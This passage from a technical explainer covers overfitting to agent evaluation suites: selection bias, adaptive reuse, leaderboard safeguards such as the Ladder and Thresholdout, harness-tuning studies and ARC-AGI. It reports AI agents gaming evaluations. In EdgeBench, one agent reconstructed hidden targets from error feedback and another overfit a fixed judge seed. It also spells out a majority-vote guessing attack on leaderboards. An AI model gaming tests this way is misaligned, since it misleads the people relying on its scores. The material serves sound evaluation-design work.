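If the first leader's true score is 70%, a later leader's is 80% and the final leader's is 78%, the search has lost a fifth of its improvement. If the fraction lost is above 1, the final leader is worse than the first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, using separate test data to estimate the true scores. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning. About 30% lost at least a tenth of the improvement, including 10% that ended up worse than they started. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score at any point, because the fraction of improvement lost is unreliable when the improvement is close to zero. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended up worse than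 they started.

Overtuning was almost absent in one collection but occurred in more than half of all runs in two others. In the collection the researchers studied most closely, larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made overtuning rarer and milder. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect levelled off.

All of these runs come from supervised learning. Overtuning may well be more common in reinforcement learning, where results vary more between runs. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which setting aside extra data for the final choice gave worse models, because it left less data for tuning. But a team with a level generator can avoid this trade-off by making more levels.

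### Choosing what to select on

If the team's generator can produce the kind of variation that its claim covers, it should select on fresh draws. All the candidates should play the same new batch of levels, so that the batch's difficulty affects them equally. The winner should then play another new batch, and the team should report only that score. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ independently drawn tasks, the selection bias is never more than

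$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}},$$

however correlated the errors are and however much the candidates differ. To keep the bias below 5 points with 100 candidates, a batch of 921 levels is enough.

If the claim extends beyond the generator, the team needs a feedback suite of tasks from other sources, but a small suite is only useful for choosing between a few candidates. Suppose the maze team uses the 21 mazes by designers A, B and C to choose among 100 equally good agents. It should expect a bias of about 27 points. It would do better to cut the 100 to three using a large batch of its own mazes, then use the 21 to choose between those three, which reduces the expected bias to about 9 points.

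A team that is saving its few outside tasks for the sealed test can select on unseen levels from its training generator. Selecting on the training levels themselves would favour agents that have memorised them. In the image experiments, ordinary training scored only two points lower on average when models were selected on the training domains rather than the test domain. The gap can be much larger when the training domains contain a shortcut that fails in the test domain, as in Colored MNIST. A team that suspects a similar shortcut in its own levels should vary that feature in the generator and select on the altered levels.

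## How fast repeated feedback uses up a suite

The formulas for selection bias assume that a team fixes all its candidates before testing any of them. If the team instead uses earlier scores to design later candidates, scores inflate much faster in the worst case.

Suppose a team tests $k$ candidates on $n$ independently drawn tasks, each of which a candidate passes or fails. According to Hardt and Recht, the largest error among the $k$ scores is at most of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the team fixed the candidates in advance, but it can reach order $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each candidate can depend on earlier scores. With fixed candidates, a team that doubles the number of tasks can therefore square the number of candidates and keep the scores equally accurate. A team that uses earlier scores to choose candidates may have to double the number of tasks every time it doubles the number of candidates.

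The difference comes from agents the team never builds. With 200 tasks, the first score can take 201 values, and the team might respond to each with a different second agent. Each second agent could get any of 201 scores, so there are 40,401 possible third agents. The team builds only one of them, but which one depends on the suite's tasks, so an error bound has to cover them all. Each look multiplies the number of possible agents by 201, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $k$.

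### Scoring 94% by guessing

A simple procedure shows that errors can grow this fast. It is a variant of an attack that *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) used to test competition leaderboards. Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no tasks, and we know nothing about the answers.

1. Write $k$ lists of random answers, with one answer per task.
2. Submit each list and note whether it scores above or below half.
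3. In every list that scored below half, flip all the answers.
4. For each task, take the answer that most of the lists now give, and submit the result.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. After the flips every list scores at least half, and the average rises to about $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt n$. On any one task, each list is now slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Among $k$ lists, right votes therefore outnumber wrong ones by about $0.8k/\sqrt n$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k$. Dividing the first number by the second gives the expected score of the majority vote:

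$$\Phi\big(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table compares this with simply keeping the best of the original lists.

| Random lists, for 200 tasks | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| 200 | 60% | 79% | 50% |
| 800 | 61% | 94% | 50% |

The procedure uses only one bit from each submission: whether the score was above or below 50%. It would therefore still work if a team hid the exact scores and reported only that bit.

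With exact scores, a deliberate cheat can do even better by changing one answer at a time and watching the total, which reveals all 200 answers in about 200 submissions. AI agents have found similar methods. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on long tasks with repeated feedback, reports that during its development an agent received the size of its error on each case of a prediction task. The agent treated these errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions.

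### When this applies to agents

The majority vote works on an agent only if the agent can tell the tasks apart and act differently on each one. An agent that recognises 20 mazes from their opening views could do this. Tuning a learning rate or an exploration bonus would not make this possible, because it changes behaviour on every task at once, and nobody can combine two learning rates and keep the lucky results of both.

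Random choices also have to affect the result reasonably often. In a maze with 15 two-way turnings, a random route succeeds about once in 33,000 attempts. Nearly all random agents would score zero, so there would be almost no differences in score to base the vote on. And if the evaluator draws new tasks for every submission, there are no fixed answers to accumulate.

Language-model agents easily meet the first condition, since each task has its own text and the harness can treat different texts differently. A team runs a weaker version of the majority vote when it tries many small additions to a harness and combines all those that raised the score. Automated optimisers do this much faster than people. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that one of them, GEPA, made strong gains on the tasks it was tuned on but transferred weakly or even negatively to new ones.

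### Thresholdout

One remedy is to let developers reach the hidden tasks only through a program that controls what they learn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents one such program, called Thresholdout. The developers can still use a training set freely.

1. The developers submit a candidate, and Thresholdout computes its score on both sets.
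2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the training score. The developers learn only that the hidden score is close to it.
3. If the scores differ by more, Thresholdout returns the hidden score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that changing any single hidden example would barely affect the answers. Computer scientists first developed this property, called *differential privacy*, to protect personal records. Here it prevents candidates from fitting individual examples. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the budget for large differences grows more slowly than the square of that size.

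Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in training, and combined them by vote. No classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy, but when the analyst checked correlations directly on the hidden set, the final classifier scored over 63% on it. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, they made 20 attributes weakly predictive of the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

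The threshold in these experiments was 4 points, lower than the proof requires, and the researchers say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. Those values would be unworkable for a small suite. The theorem requires about 1.3 million hidden tasks to guarantee errors below 10 points over 50 queries with 95% confidence, even if the budget allows only one large difference.

The two sets that Thresholdout compares should come from the same source, because otherwise a real difference in difficulty will keep using up the budget. A team could get two matching sets by splitting its transfer suite, but splitting 200 tasks would leave only 100 in each. An agent that passes half of all such tasks would then get scores more than 4 points apart about half the time through luck alone. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to a generator that can supply thousands of tasks.

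### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method needs no second set. They observed that a leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best submission so far, so it can say very little about the others. The Ladder works like this:

1. Score the first submission and publish the result as the best so far.
2. Score each later submission privately.
3. If it beats the best score by more than a fixed margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
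4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, there can be only about 20 improvements, however many submissions the developers make. For every other submission, they learn only that it failed to improve by that margin. This allows far fewer possible feedback histories than publishing every score would, so the error bound has to cover fewer possible agents.

Blum and Hardt prove that the published score is never off by more than order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness and reduced the error to roughly $n^{-0.4}$. No leaderboard can achieve an error below order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, the rate for candidates fixed in advance.

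The right margin is hard to guess before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best task by task, and publishes the new score only if the lead is larger than one standard error of the difference. For pass-or-fail tasks, count a win when only the new agent passes and a loss when only the current best does. Wins must then exceed losses by more than roughly the square root of the number of tasks on which the two agents' results differ. If they differ on 20 tasks, the new agent has to win at least 13 of them. The test is lenient, since an equally good agent would pass it about 15% of the time.

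The researchers attacked this version with random guesses, using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard. A standard leaderboard, like those on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, soon gave the combined guess a strongly inflated score. Under the Ladder, the attacker could use only guesses that set a new record, and the inflation was no more than expected from picking the best of $k$ random guesses. Records quickly become rare. Among 1,000 equally good random guessers, only seven or eight on average beat everyone before them.

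They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The Ladder changed a few rankings in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed.

Running a separate Ladder for each participant weakens the protection, because participants can pool what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same applies when colleagues with one account each share their results.

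### Why scores for separate tasks weaken the Ladder

The Ladder's protection depends on new records being rare, which is true when there is only one ranking. Many benchmarks also publish scores for separate groups of tasks, and readers weight the groups according to their own needs. Suppose a suite has two groups, and a team submits three agents in order:

| Agent | Navigation tasks | Tool-use tasks | Average |
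| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The third agent doesn't set a record on a leaderboard of average scores, so the Ladder releases no information about it. But it is easily the best agent for someone who cares only about tool use, and a leaderboard that has to serve that person too must release some information about it.

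Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how much protection this costs. They ask how many test examples a leaderboard needs if it must report the best score so far accurately under any weighting that a user requests. With a small, fixed number of groups, the answer grows with $\log k$, as it does for a single ranking. But it also rises exponentially with the number of groups. Once that number reaches some constant multiple of $\log k$, the answer grows with $\sqrt k$, and the Ladder's advantage over estimating every submission's score is gone. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by ten. (The $\sqrt k$ figure assumes a leaderboard that adds well-chosen noise. Publishing exact scores is worse, because an error of $\sqrt{k/n}$ means that the number of examples has to grow with $k$ itself.)

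The $\sqrt k$ factor remains even if the leaderboard shows only the leader under each weighting. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can rank agents on only one group at a time, the $\sqrt k$ factor appears only when there are about as many groups as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten groups of tasks each. They picked two models that tended to fail on different questions, then built thousands of *routers*, each of which sends every question to one of the two models by a random rule. After submitting the routers, they combined the promising ones by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback:

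- **Totals only:** the leaderboard reveals a router's total score if it sets a new record.
- **Group scores:** the leaderboard reveals a router's score on every group, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

The researchers randomly split the questions into a leaderboard set and a held-out set, and repeated the attack 250 times. The *score gap* is the largest difference in a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out set. The table gives the value that one trial in ten exceeded. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the leaderboard set but not on the held-out set.

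| Benchmark | Leaderboard questions | Score gap, totals only | Score gap, group scores | False winners, totals only | False winners, group scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

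The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Part of each gap comes from chance in how the questions were divided, so comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative than looking at either gap alone.

HELM Lite is the clearest example of this mechanism. When the leaderboard gave group scores, it revealed about 13,000 of more than 32,000 random routers. When it gave only totals, it revealed a router in fewer than one trial in 100.

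Publishing only totals also produced false winners, especially on LiveBench, where the leaderboard had only 204 questions. But these leaderboards published every new record, however small the improvement. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8% with totals only, and from 93% to 67% with group scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further, though a large enough margin also hides real improvements.

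### Whether ordinary development behaves this way

Agent developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary work. Evidence from single-score leaderboards is mostly reassuring. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

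Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons. First, real models resemble one another, and a better model seldom fails on an example that a worse one gets right, so a series of real models covers far fewer combinations of answers than a series of random lists. Second, researchers tend to ignore small changes and build only on clear improvements, much as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken the second reason when developers follow many scores at once.

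A third possible reason is that successful methods are usually simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, using scores on a validation set as feedback. A second program compressed each successful strategy to 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words), which left little room for the peculiarities of the validation set. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the strategy without access to that set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent's model was no more than 5% worse than the original.

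The same researchers then replaced the scores with one-bit feedback, so an agent learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On held-out data from all eight datasets, the resulting models matched or slightly outperformed those developed with full scores. If this is typical, developers gain less from detailed scores than they might expect.

But the researchers could also make their agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score no matter what. In these runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The main experiments also used at least 5,000 validation examples per dataset, so their good results are weak evidence about a suite of 200 tasks.

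Agents that can submit as often as they like may overfit without such an instruction. During *EdgeBench*'s development, one agent scored 301.5 on the random seed that the judge always used, but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. Another submitted 311 times to a task where luck affected the score, with a best result of 1,501 and an average of 484. The benchmark's designers revised or excluded the affected tasks. They also limited submissions, imposed waiting periods, combined detailed results into less revealing ones and began scoring agents on several hidden seeds.

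### A feedback budget for 200 tasks

Bertran and colleagues' one-bit Ladder comes with a formula that a team can use to plan its own limits. The team decides in advance on a maximum number of submissions, $T$, and a maximum number of improvements, after which feedback stops. The first submission counts as an improvement. With 95% confidence, the private score of every improvement, including the $j$-th, is within

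$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of the candidate's true pass rate. $N_j$ counts the ways in which the first $j$ improvements could have fallen among the submissions. The $\delta_j$ divide the 5% chance of being wrong among the permitted improvements, here equally.

The table applies this formula to 200 independently drawn tasks. For comparison, it also gives the limits obtained by counting possible agents when the team returns exact totals and when it returns one bit with no cap on improvements.

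| Submissions | Exact totals | One bit each | One bit each, capped improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 12 | 39 points | 17 points | 15 points (3 improvements) |
| 20 | 51 points | 21 points | 17 points (4 improvements) |
| 50 | 81 points | 31 points | 23 points (7 improvements) |

These limits cover the worst case, and real errors will usually be much smaller. In Bertran and colleagues' one-bit runs on classification tasks, validation and held-out scores never differed by more than 1.9 points, though those runs used far more than 200 examples. But once the team has seen 50 exact totals on 200 tasks, the limits no longer give it a useful guarantee.

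One-bit feedback has an obvious cost, which is that developers can't see why an agent failed. A reasonable compromise is to give up some of the tasks completely and guard the rest:

| | 40 open tasks | 160 guarded tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may query | anyone on the team | one evaluator, on behalf of the whole team |
| How often | no limit | 12 submissions in total, stopping after the third improvement |
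| What comes back | scores and replays for every task | whether the agent clearly beat the best so far |
| How to treat the score | as a training score | as accurate to within 17 points, at worst |

The team should draw the 40 open tasks at random so that the guarded tasks still represent the whole suite. If the tasks come from only a few designers, the 17-point figure will be too optimistic, because the formula treats every task as an independent draw.

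The evaluator should keep one Ladder for everyone, including any automated search, and count every candidate that the search submits. Daily or weekly limits slow a search, but the error depends on the total number of submissions, so the total needs a limit too. Resubmitting an unchanged agent also counts as a submission. If luck affects the results, the evaluator can run each agent on several hidden seeds and average the scores.

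The self-adjusting rule from the Ladder is a sensible default for the margin. If the suite has several groups of tasks, the team should fix their weights before the first submission and return a result only for the weighted total. Anyone who wants to know about one group, such as tool use, can look at the open tasks.

With only twelve submissions, the team should first screen candidates on fresh levels from its own generator. Some teams will need more feedback, and the best solution for them is more tasks. With 5,000 guarded tasks, a team could make 50 submissions and accept seven improvements while keeping the error under 5 points.

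## Checking whether a transfer score still holds

Limits on feedback keep a transfer score from becoming too inaccurate, but they don't show how inaccurate it is. To measure that, a team has to run the agent on tasks that never influenced it. The table lists four checks, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

| Check | Instance overfitting | Generator overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
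| Fresh draws from the same generator | reveals it | cannot reveal it |
| One generator regularity changed | cannot reveal it, if both versions are new | reveals it for that regularity |
| Tasks by other authors | reveals it, mixed with other causes | reveals it, even for regularities nobody suspected |
| Control agent without transfer feedback | shows whether feedback caused a drop | shows whether feedback caused a drop |

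Testing the agent on freshly drawn tasks takes only computing time. If its score drops, the new score is the more reliable one, and the agent has memorised tasks or the team picked it partly because it got lucky on the original ones. The size of the drop helps to tell which, since the best of 100 equally good agents, chosen on 20 tasks, should lose about 28 points through luck alone.

The next check requires control over the generator and a guess about what the agent relies on. The team generates new mazes, makes a copy of each with one change, and compares the agent's results on both. For the mazes with north exits, flipping the maze upside down works well because it moves the exit to the south wall without changing the difficulty. If the agent solves 90% of the originals and 20% of the copies, it must depend on the exit's direction or on something else that flipped, such as the starting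 point.

Tasks written by people outside the team can expose a regularity that nobody on the team has thought of, but a lower score on those tasks may only mean that they are harder.

A control agent can show whether the new tasks are harder than the suite. The team trains it in the same way but without transfer feedback, then runs both agents on the suite and the new tasks. This takes at least one more training run. A copy of the agent saved before the feedback began can be used instead without that extra run, though it has had less training. For a language-model agent, the original harness can serve as the control.

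If both agents' scores drop equally, feedback probably didn't cause the drop, but the agents may still share a fault. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin learned to do so from ordinary training levels, so a control trained on those levels would have run past it too.

### Reading a drop on harder tasks

Suppose the two agents get these scores:

| | Suite | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with feedback | 80% | 50% |
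| Control agent | 60% | 40% |

The new tasks are probably harder, since feedback can't explain the control's 20-point drop. Subtracting 20 from the first agent's 30-point drop leaves 10 points that difficulty doesn't explain.

Subtracting percentages is crude because the same increase in difficulty lowers a score by more points near 50% than near 90%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, got a better fit by converting each score with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the simplest version of their model, harder tasks lower every converted score by the same amount. The control goes from 0.25 to −0.25, a fall of 0.51. The first agent starts at 0.84, so difficulty alone should lower it to 0.33, or 63%. It scored 50%, which leaves 13 points unexplained. This version assumes that difficulty varies equally within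 both sets of tasks. A team with several control agents could instead estimate how much that variation differs between the sets.

### How many tasks a check needs

Small suites can reveal only large drops. Take an agent with a true pass rate near 50%, and a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $n$ suite tasks and $m$ fresh ones, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

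$$2.8\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

| Suite tasks | As many fresh tasks | Unlimited fresh tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 44 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 3.5 points |

The score on a small suite is uncertain, and even unlimited fresh tasks can't reduce that uncertainty. If feedback has inflated a score on 20 tasks by 20 points, this check will miss the inflation more often than not, so finding no significant drop with such a suite is only weak evidence that the score still holds.

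Perfect scores are easier to check. An agent that passes 80% of all possible tasks has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 out of 20. If an agent passes every task in a 20-task suite but only 80% of a large number of newly drawn tasks, that is good evidence that the suite score was inflated.

Pairing tasks also reduces the number needed to detect a drop. When a team compares each maze with its upside-down copy, only the pairs with different results matter. If results differ in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point drop, compared with 1,570 tasks in each group without pairing.

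A control agent can improve precision in the same way if it behaves much like the agent under test. If the two get different results on 10% of tasks, a comparison using 200 suite tasks and unlimited fresh ones can detect an extra drop of about 6 points instead of 10. If they differ on more than a quarter of tasks, comparing their drops is noisier than measuring the tested agent's drop alone. The comparison still helps avoid blaming feedback for a drop caused by harder tasks.

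Outside tasks need larger samples, because results on tasks by the same designer tend to be correlated. If the correlation between any two mazes by the same designer is 0.2, 30 mazes from three designers give about as much information as 11 independent mazes, and 30 from ten designers give about as much as 21.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Image classification provides the best evidence that a test can stay valid after heavy reuse. Researchers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that four of their models classified correctly.

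| Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (best on the original images) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

These drops are large, but they don't look like the result of reusing the test set. The better models tended to drop slightly less, whereas reuse should have made later models drop most, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. Each extra point on the original ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

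Difficulty is a more likely cause. Paid workers checked the pool of images that ImageNet comes from, and some correct images got more of their votes than others. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from the same pool, using different cut-offs for these votes. Models scored 2 points higher on the set with the most votes than on the original images, but 12 points lower on average on the set in the table. A team that commissions new tasks could easily cause a drop of this size by accident.

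The researchers acknowledge that their replication can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's score by the same number of points. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues, largely avoids this problem. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winner, so the two should be equally hard. The study covered 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of the 34 scored by plain accuracy, all but five had an average gap between public and private scores within about 2 points. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting was typically less than a point.

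In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test set. They trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, trying 30 random combinations of settings in each search. Choosing by test score instead of validation score raised the test score by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and dataset. When every model had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. When only one model at a time had it, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. A reused suite may therefore still rank agents fairly if they have had equal access to it, but it will put a newcomer at a disadvantage. Because random search ignores earlier scores, this experiment measures selection bias and not the effect of adaptive reuse.

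Measurements support Hardt and Recht's suggestion that reusing a test set does little harm partly because real models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas the expected figure would be 62% if their errors were independent. By a standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models to within a percentage point, if researchers fix the models in advance. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold.

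The number of labels also affects how easily repeated testing leads to overfitting. With two labels, knowing that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, but with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, the number of test-set evaluations needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. They also deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet, using a good model to narrow each image down to its most likely labels. Their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 evaluations.

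### Why transfer suites are more fragile

Most of this protection is weaker for transfer suites, most obviously because they are smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Of the five competitions with large gaps, three had between 300 and 500 test examples in total, a fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the fifth did not split its examples properly at random. Noise may explain much of these gaps, but a typical transfer suite, with a few hundred tasks from a handful of designers, resembles these competitions more than it resembles ImageNet.

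Agents can also differ from one another in more targeted ways than image classifiers do, because a program that rewrites an agent's harness can add a rule for a single task.

Having many possible answers doesn't help much once an optimiser has found two harnesses that solve different tasks, because it can then use per-task scores to choose between them for each task. If each harness passes half the tasks and their failures are independent, a rule that recognises each task and picks the right harness will pass 75% of the suite after two looks. It will still pass only about half of new tasks. With total scores alone, the majority vote among random guesses needed about 200 looks at 200 tasks to reach 75%.

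Bertran and colleagues' compression test can check a transfer score without new tasks. A fresh agent builds a model from a 128-token summary of the tuned strategy. If that model scores much worse than the original on the validation set, the original score probably depended on details of the validation examples. In the runs where agents had direct access to those examples, reproduction failed at all 38 checkpoints with clear overfitting, and at only six of the other 64. The overfitting in these runs was blatant, so the test may miss subtler cases.

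There is also some evidence of a gap when nobody encourages cheating. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents. Choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The increase overstates the harm, because choosing by test score also introduces selection bias.

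### Tuned harnesses on unseen tasks

Programs that tune agents automatically can change prompts, tools and code in response to the same few scores. One safeguard is to run a sealed test after the search ends, which *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls "certify-after-search". Several recent studies have tested harnesses on unseen tasks in a similar way.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. They started from a minimal harness with a single tool. A language model read records of earlier attempts, including test results, and rewrote the harness over several rounds. The researchers used 45 tasks for this tuning, chose the best version on ten more, and ran it on the remaining 34, with the original harness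 as the control. The table gives the percentage of the 34 unseen tasks that each model solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Original harness | Tuned harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

The average gain was zero, and individual models' scores changed by about one attempt out of 68. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Even if a new harness solved every task the original did, it would have to solve six more of the 34, a gain of about 18 percentage points, for a single run to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

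Wang and colleagues seem to overstate these results when they see signs of severe overfitting in them. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the tuned harnesses averaged 69.7%, 6.5 points more than on the unseen tasks. But the original harness also scored higher on the full set (67.6% against 63.2%), so about 4.4 of those points probably come from the unseen tasks being harder. This comparison is rough because the tuned harnesses came from separate searches. Even on the tasks used for tuning, the gain was only 2.1 points. Running the original harness five times and counting any passing attempt raised the score to 82.0%, so a team should also check that an apparent improvement doesn't just come from extra attempts.

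The same study found much larger gains in long games, including an increase from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. But these gains are not evidence of transfer, because the agent adapted its harness separately to each game and was scored on that same game.

Other studies report gains on unseen tasks, though some of the gains are too small to interpret. In *DarwinX* (2026), a harness was tuned on 94 tasks and tested on 41 unseen tasks with two models. With each model, it solved three more unseen tasks than the starting harness. Even if it solved every task that the starting harness did, a three-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

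*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Four models each rewrote their own 49-line harness over five rounds, using tasks from five benchmarks. On unseen tasks from those benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another. Of the two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than it had with its starting harness.

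Xu's design gave the model less opportunity to fit particular tasks. Each round used 60 new tasks, no task appeared twice, and the model worked under a shrinking limit on new lines of code. Xu introduced the limit after early runs filled the harness with patterns that held only for individual tasks. In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a more direct rule. They reject any edit that names a specific task or responds to words found only in particular tasks, and they report that their harness transfers to unseen tasks. These precautions may explain why Xu found gains where Wang and colleagues found none, but Xu also used newer models and more varied tasks.

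Xu then tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in the tuning. It beat the starting harness by about 12.5 points on average, but most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, and scores on the other four changed little. Any claim about new benchmarks would therefore rest on a sample of five, with a clear gain on one.

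## How long public transfer tests have lasted: the ARC-AGI series

Those studies tested each harness soon after tuning it, but a public benchmark has to stay informative for years while thousands of developers try to raise their scores on it. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now maintains the benchmark, which is in its third version, and runs a yearly competition.

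### Puzzles, games and three levels of secrecy

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right. People write the puzzles by hand and give each one a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for a particular puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Solving them takes no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that young children have, such as objects and simple counting. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

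ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the actions do and how to win. If a good first-time human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%.

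Comparisons between people and agents are easy to misread because the 100% figure reported for humans is not on the scale used for agents. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games on the agents' scale.

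The foundation divides its tasks into three sets:

| | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 120, plus a larger training set | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 25 | 55 | 55 |
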